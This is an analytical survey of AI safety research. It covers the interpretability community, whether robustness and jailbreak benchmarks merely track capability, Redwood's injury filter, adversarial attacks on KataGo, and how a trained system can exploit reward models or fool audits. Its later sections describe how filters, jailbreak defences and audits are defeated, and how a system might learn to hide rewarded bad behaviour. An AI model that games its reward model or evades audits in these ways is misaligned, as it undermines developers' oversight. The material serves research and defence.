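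Saphra and Wiegreffe had published in the older community, so they are not neutral about who ignored whom. Much of their evidence for the clash comes from social media posts. But they discussed the history with Olah and Nanda, and they credit the newcomers with much of the field's popularity. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, gives a similar account of the clash.

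The label soon became a weaker sign of researchers' motives. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, gave millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, and students wanted to work on it. NLP researchers increasingly adopted the term. Someone who studies how models represent grammar might now call the work mechanistic to attract students and grants, without being worried about catastrophe.

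### The safety community's institutions

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the epistemic culture of the wider AI safety community, meaning the practices by which it decides what it knows. According to a summary by CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, this culture has four main sites: career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the culture fuses members' moral convictions with their claims to knowledge.

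Research is only one of those four sites. A computer-vision researcher can publish on adversarial examples for years without asking a safety organisation for career advice or entering one of its competitions. Someone who has sought that advice and entered those competitions has probably learned which problems the community considers urgent, and why. Community membership is therefore a real social distinction, even between groups that use identical methods. But members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, so a person's employer doesn't reliably show whether they belong.

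Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building separate institutions, researchers worried about existential risk avoided some of academia's drawbacks but may also have lost some of its strengths. The clash over interpretability fits this description. The newcomers could work on questions that few academic departments would have funded, but they had fewer reviewers to tell them that a method already existed.

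Histories and surveys of this kind can show who belongs to a community and what its members say they want, but not whether their work reduces harm. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that people within the alignment community question the value of mechanistic interpretability, so even researchers who share a motive disagree about whether the work helps.

### Whether the two communities are merging

In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe saw some signs of unity between established NLP researchers and the newer mechanistic interpretability community. Organisers of mechanistic interpretability workshops were inviting established NLP researchers to speak, and members of the newer community were submitting more papers to general machine-learning conferences. They still mostly avoided the specialised NLP venues, as Nanda had conceded at a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023.

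Joint work has since become easy to find. Sharkey and colleagues include people from safety organisations such as Apollo Research and FAR AI, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from universities. Saphra co-wrote *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe had complained that popular guides to the field started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, but this survey's history goes back to work from 1969 and gives the NLP studies of 2016 to 2019 a prominent place. Barez and colleagues write that scattered communities "increasingly converged under this term".

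The evidence is mixed. *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that academia has not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic", which is hard to reconcile with Saphra and Wiegreffe's account of NLP researchers embracing it. Neither source counted how many people use the term. Large joint papers also attract the researchers most willing to cooperate, so they may exaggerate how far others have moved toward cooperation. Comparing whom the two groups cited before and after 2023 would be a better test.

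If the communities are merging, "mechanistic" will become a worse guide to who is doing safety research. Barez and colleagues include much early work in the history of mechanistic interpretability, although they say that concern about AI safety did not drive the oldest of it. Saphra and Wiegreffe expect that if the alignment community lost interest, many researchers might leave and some funding might disappear, but other researchers would continue out of curiosity and a belief that people should understand the tools they use. On that view, the safety community has mainly contributed by making the field much larger, since some of the research would have happened anyway.

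## Whether robustness benchmarks measure more than general capability

If a robustness score rises whenever models become more capable, a researcher who raises it may only have built a more capable model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested dozens of models to find out how often scores on AI safety benchmarks rise with general capability. Safetywashing means presenting a gain in capabilities as a gain in safety, and they wanted to measure it rather than argue about it. In effect, they quantified the differential criterion, under which work is safety research if it improves safety more than it improves capabilities.

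### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues started with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Their main results cover 26 chat models, which are trained to follow instructions, and 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. A score of 60% can be excellent on one benchmark and poor on another, so they rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

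They then needed a single capabilities score for each model. A plain average would give every benchmark the same weight. Principal component analysis instead finds the weights that spread the models out as much as possible, and these weights make up the first principal component. If $B_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, and $w_j$ is that benchmark's weight, the model's capabilities score is

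$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij}$$

The capabilities score, a single number summarizing 12 benchmarks, captured 70.8% of the variation in the benchmark scores. With enough models, it would have captured little more than a twelfth if the benchmarks had been unrelated. Capabilities scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, and are meaningful only for comparing these models with one another.

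Finally, Ren and colleagues gave the models each safety benchmark, arranged the scores so that higher meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between safety and capability. This correlation compares only the order of the models. If there are $n$ models and no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

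Suppose five invented models rank from 1 (best) to 5 on capability, and two safety benchmarks, X and Y, rank them as follows.

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on X | $d^2$ for X | Rank on Y | $d^2$ for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 32 |

With five models, $n(n^2-1)$ is 5 × 24 = 120, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/120 = 0.9 for X and 1 − (6 × 32)/120 = −0.6 for Y. Ren and colleagues would write these as 90% and −60%. The ranking on X is almost the same as the capability ranking. On Y, the more capable models tend to be less safe.

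Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is under 40%. They also point out that the capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure looks like one more capability benchmark. This comparison is slightly unfair because the 67.5% is for pairs of single benchmarks, whereas they compare each safety benchmark with a combined capability score, which is less noisy and therefore easier to correlate with. The 12 capability benchmarks correlate with the combined score at about 83% on average, though partly because each contributes to it. A safety benchmark at 67% is probably somewhat more distinct from capability than it first appears.

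### Robustness tests fall into two groups

ANLI tests whether language models can tell if one statement follows from another, using examples that people wrote to fool the best models of the time. AdvGLUE consists of questions from GLUE, an older language test, with typos, changed words and other distractions added. The three jailbreak tests combine harmful requests from HarmBench with prompts written by people, prompts written by another language model (TAP), or strings of text computed by a program (GCG). For image classifiers, ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that are hard to classify, while the gradient-based attack changes pixel values by up to 8/255.

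| Test | Type of model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Image | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Language | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ (stronger attacks) | Language | 45.8% |
| GCG jailbreaks | Language | −28.4% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Language | −31.4% |
| Gradient-based attack | Image | −41.8% |
| TAP jailbreaks | Language | −42.8% |

A larger model will usually do better on ANLI even if nobody has worked on its robustness. The same is true of AdvGLUE, and the attacks seem to explain little of this, because scores on the original GLUE questions already have a 61.7% correlation with capability.

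To isolate the effect of the attacks, researchers could measure how far they lower each model's score. If one model falls from 90% to 70% and another from 70% to 60%, the first still has the better AdvGLUE score, but it lost twice as many points. Early researchers on corrupted images controlled for capability in this way, but according to Ren and colleagues, later researchers gradually returned to measures that did not.

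The choice of measure mattered as much for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But a common measure, the Brier score, gives them errors of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure that leaves accuracy out.

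The jailbreak tests behave very differently from ANLI. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on fixed collections of hard examples are more likely to correlate with capability than scores on attacks that adapt to the model. That doesn't fit the jailbreak tests well, since their prompts were also fixed, reused from attacks made for other models. A simpler explanation is that a model has to give the right answer to pass ANLI, but can pass a jailbreak test just by refusing, which takes little ability.

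A weak model may also pass a jailbreak test because its attempt at a harmful answer is useless. Results for 27 base models, which have not had chat training, suggest that this happens. Ren and colleagues say that using base models generally doesn't change their findings much, but for human-written jailbreaks the correlation was −79.2%, compared with −31.4% for chat models. The base models had little or no training to refuse, so those that passed were probably often the ones that could not do what the attacker wanted.

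A negative correlation eases the concern about safetywashing, since nobody can raise the score just by making the model bigger. But the test may still measure little besides capability, because at −79.2%, capability predicts the order of the models about as well as it would at 79.2%, only in reverse. The weaker correlations for chat models, −28.4% and −31.4%, leave more room for the test to measure something else. They are also compatible with no relation at all, since with 26 models, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond 39% in either direction about one time in 20. Eight of the 26 are different sizes of the same Qwen model, so the sample has fewer than 26 independent cases.

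The contrast between the two image tests is harder to interpret because Ren and colleagues used different models for each. They ran ImageNet-A on standard classifiers but the gradient-based attack mainly on adversarially trained ones. Of the 64 networks they list for the attack, 52 are versions of four designs, and most of these versions differ only in the kind and strength of their adversarial training. Ren and colleagues measured capability here by ordinary accuracy, which adversarial training lowers, so the −41.8% may mostly reflect that effect. It doesn't show how robustness changes as ordinary classifiers improve.

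### Arguments for and against robustness as a safety subject

Ren and colleagues also set out the usual arguments for and against studying robustness for safety, and label both sides "dubious". Supporters argue that robustness concerns the worst case rather than the average. They say that someone who can tolerate more poison is not more intelligent, and that a program that survives malformed input is not generally faster. They add that the problem may persist because attackers improve along with defenders, and that an advanced AI could exploit flaws in the networks that score its behaviour.

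Others argue that robustness is simply capability, because an unreliable self-driving car is a less capable car and a model that resists attacks must have learned to generalise better. Some say that a superintelligent system would not be fooled by tiny changes to a picture, so progress in AI will solve the problem by itself. Some also consider malicious use a distraction because, if nobody can control a sufficiently advanced AI, the outcome will be equally bad whoever builds it.

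Ren and colleagues object that these arguments sound equally plausible for every robustness test, yet the tests gave opposite results. The worst-case argument implies that ANLI should be distinct from capability, since people wrote its examples to make models fail. If robustness is capability, more capable models should resist jailbreaks better. Each argument was wrong about at least one group of tests, so Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers have to measure how robustness relates to capability.

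This is a good reply to claims about how current models behave. But correlations among chat models from 2024 can't show whether a superintelligence would make simple mistakes, or whether preventing misuse is pointless if nobody can control AI.

### How safetywashing happens

Ren and colleagues describe three causes of safetywashing. The first is association, where people assume work is about safety because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it, even if it would look like ordinary capabilities research coming from anyone else. The second is public relations, where companies report scores that rise with capability to look responsible. The third is funding, since researchers can make capabilities work more attractive to some funders by describing it as safety.

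The paper has little evidence on how common any of these is. Its clearest example is Google DeepMind's use of a bias test called BBQ in a report on its Gemma models. One part of BBQ contains questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, to test whether the model falls back on a stereotype. In the other part, the text includes the answer, for comparison. Scores on this second part correlate with capability at 76.8%, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result. A high correlation shows only that this kind of mistake is easy to make, and doesn't show that anyone intended to mislead.

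Hendrycks and Steven Basart had helped create ImageNet-A, which did worst of all the robustness tests by this standard, so the authors were not simply promoting their own benchmarks. However, several of them had also worked on HarmBench, which did well.

### Problems with using correlation as a criterion

A low correlation with general capability doesn't show that a benchmark is any good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would measure nothing, but its correlation with capability would be close to zero.

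The result also depends on which models are included. A reader called shash42 raised this in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post about the study. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models may have had more safety training, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other. The reader added that someone could make a benchmark's correlation with capability look lower by picking models with extra safety training.

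Safeguards can change quickly. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the effort experts needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed 40-fold for certain kinds of request.

One of the study's authors, adamk, largely agreed with the reader that the correlations depend on the models and capability benchmarks used, and said they may not hold for more capable models or new safety techniques. Still, adamk called them "a practical starting point" for working out which problems will persist as models grow, and thought the method made most sense for models with similar training, or even from one family.

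Another reader, nostalgebraist, asked about the size of the changes. A safety score could rise from 50.0% for the weakest model to 50.5% for the strongest, with each more capable model scoring slightly higher than the last. The Spearman correlation would be 100%, but no company would advertise the improvement, and a new safety technique that raised the score to 70% would stand out. adamk accepted that a benchmark like this would usually be a poor tool for safetywashing despite its high correlation.

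A property that improves with capability may still need attention. adamk and colleagues would leave such properties to capabilities researchers because they expect the problems to shrink as models improve, but a rank correlation doesn't show how fast that will happen. If each new generation of self-driving cars misread slightly fewer altered signs, the correlation would be perfect, and people could still die in crashes for decades.

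Like the counterfactual criterion, this one can disqualify a subject because researchers succeeded at it. adamk and colleagues hope researchers will find training methods that make as many safety properties as possible improve along with capabilities. If a method did this for jailbreak resistance, it would also make that resistance look like a capability.

Finally, Ren and colleagues measured differences between models, whereas a research project usually changes one model. A group could take a fixed model, apply a new defence and raise its AdvGLUE score without making it any more capable. That would be differential safety progress, even though AdvGLUE correlates with capability at 65.5% across models. Ren and colleagues know that researchers can hold the model constant, but don't trust them to keep doing so once a benchmark becomes popular. They therefore advise building benchmarks that control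 for capability by design. This is sensible advice for choosing benchmarks, but it can't be used to classify individual projects.

### Results on newer models

The capabilities score still summarizes most of the variation in newer models' results. *One Capability or Many* (2026) found that the first principal component captured 79.4% of the variation in scores among frontier models.

Newer evidence on robustness comes partly from contests in which people attack models for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one with 22 frontier models and 1.8 million attempted attacks. More capable models seemed somewhat less vulnerable, but the pattern was inconsistent. For example, attackers had very different success rates against o3-mini and o4-mini, which had comparable capabilities. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues,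 2026) reports on a later contest with 13 models and about 272,000 attempts, and compares attackers' success against each model with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

In *Safety, or Just Capability*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran their own jailbreak test, which put 50 forbidden requests into three published jailbreak templates. They ran it on 21 models from 2024 and 2025, then on a group of 41, and measured capability with two knowledge tests. A positive figure in the table means that more capable models were safer.

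| Source | Models | Attack | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | Three sets of jailbreaks | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 frontier models | Prompt injection | +0.31 |
| Wang and colleagues | 21 models | Three jailbreak templates | +0.08 |
| Wang and colleagues | 41 models, including those 21 | Three jailbreak templates | +0.34 |

The sign has changed, but the correlations are still weak. If capability and prompt-injection robustness were unrelated, a sample of 13 models would produce a figure as large as 0.31 about 30% of the time. The rise from 0.08 to 0.34 could also be due to chance. Frontier models are all fairly capable, which tends to weaken any correlation, but even models of similar ability differ greatly in robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, while attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts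 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its robustness more than its capability does. Within Anthropic's Claude family, however, the more capable models were more robust. Attackers succeeded in 1.3% of attempts against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Someone who looked only at these three models might infer that the contest measured capability.

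Other evidence suggests that greater capability does not reliably make models more robust. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary results from several benchmarks in which more capable models were more vulnerable to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. The UK AI Security Institute found that more capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards, according to techUK's summary of its findings, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

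Correlations from small samples of models can be badly misleading. Wang and colleagues also used R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe from unsafe records of what an AI agent did. The share of safe records that a model recognised correlated with general knowledge at 0.85 across their first nine models, but at 0.16 across 20 models. Under the 40% rule, adding the other 11 models would have changed the measure's classification from a capability test to a distinct safety test.

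Even if jailbreak tests don't mainly measure capability, they may measure something other than robustness. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Like Ren and colleagues, they found that scores on some safety tests, including those on ethics and bias, closely followed capability. Scores on tests of whether models refuse harmful requests did not. But models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a good score may partly reflect general caution.

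Wang and colleagues found a similar ambiguity. Models that did well on their jailbreak test also did well on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes. The correlation was 0.72 after they adjusted for general knowledge, so the two tests seem to measure something in common besides capability, which could be resistance to misuse or just a readiness to refuse. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt as safe. The safest of the 18 models they compared was Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest on science questions.

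How researchers score a test also matters. Desai and colleagues found that a multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests in which a language model judges free-form answers. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, the use of a language model as judge predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. They got similar results for models from before and after October 2024, so the pattern is unlikely to be peculiar to older models. Part of the gap between ANLI and the jailbreak tests may therefore come from scoring, because ANLI has an answer key and HarmBench relies mainly on a model as judge.

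*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes a check that needs only one model. Researchers would give the model a different personality while keeping its capability score the same. If its safety score changed, the safety benchmark would have to be measuring something besides capability.

### The missing results on interpretability

Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and trojan detection because these areas had no well-established benchmarks. Their finding that around half of safety benchmarks correlate with general capability is therefore not evidence about interpretability. Desai and colleagues didn't cover interpretability either, as their safety benchmarks concern refusal, excessive refusal, the detection of unsafe content, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour.

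The method would be hard to apply to interpretability even with better benchmarks, because it needs a safety score for each model. Sparse autoencoders and saliency maps are tools that researchers use on a model, so any score would also depend on the tool. Researchers could plant a trojan in each of 26 models and record how often a given tool finds it, but a correlation between that rate and capability would have a different meaning. A strongly negative correlation would suggest that the tool fails on the most capable models, where safety researchers may need it most.

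## Experiments on robustness and the dispute over their relevance to alignment

Controlled experiments, unlike correlations across models, can measure the effect of trying to make a particular system harder to attack. The results matter for safety only if the attacks resemble something that could cause harm, and by 2018 some researchers in the field doubted that they did.

### Attackers who change as little as possible

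Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined papers that proposed defences against small changes to an input. Well over fifty of these papers used much the same rules: the attacker receives a random picture and may change it by up to a limit $\epsilon$. Many of the papers described such attacks as a security threat. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would be limited to changes that nobody could notice, but couldn't find one.

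Real attackers have more freedom. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get past a copyright detector, but viewers will accept a cropped picture. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. The most common example in the papers was an altered stop sign, like the one DARPA described a year later. But an attacker who wants a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. The car's designers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because the wind knocks them over.

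Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified pictures and hopes that the classifier gets one wrong. A defence that lowers a classifier's accuracy on such pictures from 95% to 87% helps this attacker, because the chance of misclassifying a random picture rises from 5% to 13%. Many published defences did lower accuracy on unmodified pictures.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the leading defence for handwritten-digit classifiers, by Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within the limit on image changes it was designed to withstand. When they changed the background without limit but kept each digit legible, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the image in a random direction, and half the time six or fewer tries were enough to cause an error.

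The defence was not meant to stop such attacks. But Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both this critique and one of the first papers on adversarial examples, had originally hoped that solving the toy problem of small changes would help with other problems. The best defences turned out to optimise the toy problem's measure, and their protection did not seem to extend to other problems.

Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers either to study realistic attackers or to present their work on small input changes as a contribution to core machine learning. The second option would have meant dropping security claims from many papers on adversarial examples. Goodfellow added that research on small changes could still be useful basic science and might later benefit security.

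The critique is about security and doesn't discuss alignment, but some alignment researchers had a similar complaint. One recalled whole rooms of conference posters on small variations of these attacks and defences. The researcher's impression, which wasn't based on a count, was that nearly all of them claimed to help with AI safety or alignment and that nearly all of these claims were wrong. The researcher also considered adversarial training mainly a way to raise capabilities, since it removes errors developers already know about. That view is hard to reconcile with results on image classifiers, where adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

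### Redwood Research's injury filter

Redwood Research, a safety organisation, tried to use adversarial training for a purpose closer to alignment. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) concerns settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. It uses fictional injury as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model reads three sentences of a story and must add a fourth in which nobody is injured.

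A second model, the filter, estimates the probability that the new sentence describes or implies an injury. The system keeps drawing sentences until the filter accepts one. Ziegler and colleagues set the filter to accept a sentence only if the estimated probability was below about 0.2%. It rejected more than half of the proposed sentences, but human raters found the accepted ones almost as good as unfiltered ones.

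They then had people attack the filter, trained it on the successful attacks, and repeated the process. Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples by hand. A language model paraphrased these into 12,514 more. Finally, contractors used a tool to rewrite injurious passages until the filter accepted them, which produced another 4,904. The tool suggested replacement words and highlighted the words that most influenced the filter, so the attackers were helped by a saliency map, a standard explanation method.

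Without a filter, about 2.4% of the sentences contained an injury. The filter reduced this to about 0.003% before any adversarial training and about 0.002% after all of it. The last two figures do not differ meaningfully, because each is based on two missed injuries out of 2,447. Nearly all the measured improvement on ordinary stories therefore came from a conventional classifier with a strict threshold. Adversarial training did make the filter harder to attack, as contractors using the tool needed twice as long for each success.

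A few months later, Redwood published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), in which Daniel Ziegler wrote that the filter was not robust and that the original announcement had been too positive. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one of the researchers had written a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The filter gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury and would have let it through.

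Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the filter learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. Most of their examples were also borderline, such as a vague allusion to a killing that had happened the day before, so the filter was trained on few blatant cases. Redwood had updated the filter only once while collecting attacks with the tool, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. An informal test with one contractor suggested that the tool made producing attacks ten times faster, but in later experiments it only doubled the speed.

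These weaknesses mean that the project is poor evidence against adversarial training too, since a better-run version might have worked. Ziegler's most important criticism was that the project had little relevance to alignment. The filter failed because it didn't understand that some passages implied an injury, and a larger model would probably have understood more of those passages. Redwood could have improved its results by using a larger model and still learned little about alignment, where the worry is a system that does harm while fully understanding what it is doing. Ziegler proposed tasks in which only a capable model could cause the catastrophe, so that avoiding it would require no extra ability.

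The project clearly meets the aim criterion. Ziegler and colleagues even let contractors write sentences that the story model would never produce, because a misaligned system might one day look for gaps in its filters. However, the project's effects are hard to distinguish from those of an attempt to build a better text classifier.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

A program can play the board game Go far better than any human and still not be robust. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed this for KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, by letting it play against a fixed copy. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, the second program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, and its training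 used less than 14% of the computing power that KataGo's had.

The attacking program wins by steering the game towards an unusual position in which KataGo fails to detect that a large ring of its own stones is about to be captured, not by playing better Go in general. One of the researchers learned to use this strategy without computer help and beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo chooses its moves by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations, and more search makes it stronger. An earlier attack won 99% of games when KataGo didn't search, but failed once KataGo searched 32 positions per move. The later attack won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, far more than the about 2,000 that are enough for strongly superhuman play.

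KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports what happened when researchers adapted their attack to the new versions.

| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training against this attack | 10 million | 76% |
| December 2023, after adversarial training | 4,096 | 65% |
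| May 2024, after training on further attacks | 65,536 | 56% |

The defence probably helped, because the attackers won less often against the newer versions. These versions also searched far fewer positions, which should have made them easier to beat. But a modified attack still won more than half its games against the 2024 version, which had trained on the attack that beat its predecessor. The weakness was also not subtle, since a human can easily handle the positions that confused the program.

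FAR.AI had picked Go because it expected Go programs to be unusually robust, since they are trained to beat a single opponent who is trying to make them lose. The results are strong evidence that a system can be superhuman on average and still have severe weaknesses. They are weaker evidence about general systems, whose wider knowledge might help them detect that something is wrong. A program that miscounts stones is also making a mistake rather than pursuing a goal of its own.

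### Larger models and robustness

FAR.AI suggested measuring how robustness changes with scale. Researchers already knew that a language model's general performance improves predictably as it grows, but in 2023 FAR.AI knew of no similar quantitative law for robustness. The gap between a system's usual and worst behaviour will widen if robustness improves more slowly than general performance, and will eventually close if it improves faster.

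Some results from image classifiers were encouraging. Deeper networks had better robust accuracy but about the same ordinary accuracy, and extra unlabelled pictures also helped robust accuracy more. Still, one of the best defended classifiers of 2022 labelled only 84% of ordinary photographs correctly, a rate that undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier.

Researchers can separate the effect of a language model's size from that of its safety training by training one family of models at several sizes on the same data. They also have to vary the attacker's resources, because progress in AI makes attackers stronger too. If a model becomes twice as hard to attack while its attackers become four times as capable, it is less safe than before.

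### Helper models that the trained system can exploit

FAR.AI used the Go results in a broader argument about alignment. Most plans for aligning an advanced system use other models, which FAR.AI calls helpers, to train or check the main one. One common helper is a reward model, which learns from people's judgements to score the main system's answers during training. If some bad answers get high scores, training will tend to push the main system towards them, even if the system has no hostile intent.

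Developers already see a mild form of this problem. Language reward models give high scores to some kinds of gibberish, so developers usually add a penalty that keeps the main system close to its original behaviour. FAR.AI estimated how serious the problem would be for different uses of helper systems.

| How the helper is used | Main system's ability to exploit it | Main system's incentive | Overall risk |
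|---|---|---|---|
| As a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| To help people judge work that is too hard for them to check | Medium | High | High |
| As copies of a human-imitating model that answer parts of a larger question | High | Low | Medium |
| To imitate human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| To audit the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are subjective. Imitation is relatively safe because the system gains nothing by fooling anyone, although it also limits the system to about human ability. An auditing tool, such as a method for inspecting the system's internal computations, doesn't directly reward the system either. However, if a system that a company has spent a lot of money on fails an audit, the company will probably adjust the training and try again rather than discard it. If it does this often enough, it may end up with a system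 that passes only because it fools the audit.

FAR.AI put the chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms society at 20%, of solving it only afterwards at 45%, and of never solving it at 35%. "Solving" here means only that nobody can exploit a system in practice to cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI compares the problem to cryptography, where codebreakers broke one cipher after another before designers produced some that have held up for decades.

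FAR.AI considered robustness relevant to alignment but didn't conclude that safety researchers should mostly work on it. It thought the field was crowded and had made only modest progress, and it preferred alignment methods that still work when some of the models are exploitable. For example, developers could keep auditing tools away from the main system, or use several very different checks so that one trick is unlikely to defeat them all. They could also return the main system to an earlier state whenever they improve the reward model, so that the system loses any tricks it has learned. The essay also warns against equating safety with adversarial robustness.

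### The reply that weak robustness only slows learning

Some alignment researchers doubt that reward models need to be robust at all. If a reward model overrates long answers and the main system starts to write longer and longer ones, the people who rate its answers will notice and mark them down, and developers can retrain the reward model on the new ratings. The reward model only has to be accurate on the kinds of answers that the main system currently produces. Poor robustness then means that developers need more human ratings, but larger models have tended to need fewer examples to learn the same thing. Companies also have a commercial reason to reduce that number, and some training methods don't use a separate reward model.

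The main counterargument is that the number of corrections might be enormous, because if each one fixes only a single trick, people may have to find the tricks almost one by one. Adversarial training deliberately finds and corrects such tricks, and it left both the injury filter and KataGo open to attack. Attackers can also find exploits quickly. An untrained attacker learned to beat KataGo decisively with as little as 0.3% of KataGo's own training time, or 6% against a hardened version.

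But the Go attackers trained against a fixed opponent, whereas developers can keep updating a reward model while the main system trains. The Go results therefore don't refute the reply, though they make it doubtful that occasional updates would be enough.

The two sides also disagree about what happens if the reward model fails. Optimists expect useless answers, which companies would notice early and have a strong incentive to fix. Pessimists worry that even a short period of rewarding bad behaviour could create a tendency that later training teaches the system to hide. Both sides accept that the process depends on people recognising bad answers, so it is least reliable for work that people can't judge. Researchers could test part of the disagreement by counting how many human corrections reward models of different sizes need, especially on tasks that the main system hasn't already learned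 by imitating people.

### Preventing catastrophic misuse

If a model has enough knowledge to help someone build a biological weapon, making its safeguards harder to jailbreak directly reduces the risk of a catastrophe. This simpler case for robustness doesn't involve helpers or misaligned systems, and it holds even if the model has no goals of its own.

Partial success is also more useful here than in the argument about reward models. A filter that takes twice as long to fool, like Redwood's, may deter a person with limited time and skill, and each failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice. A training process may make millions of attempts, regardless of how many fail.

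The case for robustness is strongest when the developer controls access to the model. If anyone can download it, an attacker can retrain it to comply, and resistance to jailbreaks won't help. Developers also have other ways to prevent misuse, such as checking who their customers are or removing dangerous knowledge from the model, so the benefit of robustness depends on how well those work. One researcher who argued on these grounds that robustness should count as safety research still thought it should take up no more than 5% or 10% of safety-focused researchers' work.

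### Knowing whether a defence works

Researchers have repeatedly reached wrong conclusions even about the image problem, which is comparatively easy to test. In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini showed a defence published at a leading security conference. The classifier labelled 92% of ordinary pictures correctly and, oddly, did better under the attack its designers had used. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%. He estimated that researchers had written about 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years and made very limited progress.

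Carlini advised avoiding any alignment problem that can't be solved without also solving adversarial examples. He still valued attacks as a test, because if a determined attacker can't make a model misbehave, the model is very unlikely to misbehave by chance.

Defences are harder to test on language models than on image models. An attacker can adjust a pixel slightly and calculate whether the change helps, but words cannot be adjusted by small amounts. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a workshop version of their position paper, reports that people still found better jailbreaks by hand than automated methods did. A defence that survives an automated attack may therefore fail against a person. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but doubted that anyone could do this for a language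 model.

Using language models as judges creates further problems. An attack may fool the judge as well as the model, so that a harmful answer counts as harmless. A developer could also use the judge as a filter and block every answer it considers harmful. This defence would get a perfect score, even though it would let through any harmful answer the judge missed. Another problem is that a company may change its model before anyone can repeat researchers' tests of it.

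Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a chatbot should never give instructions for a bomb, while a classifier must label a picture "guacamole" when it shows guacamole but not when it shows a cat. Rando and colleagues answer that a user can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but say researchers have barely improved the worst case.

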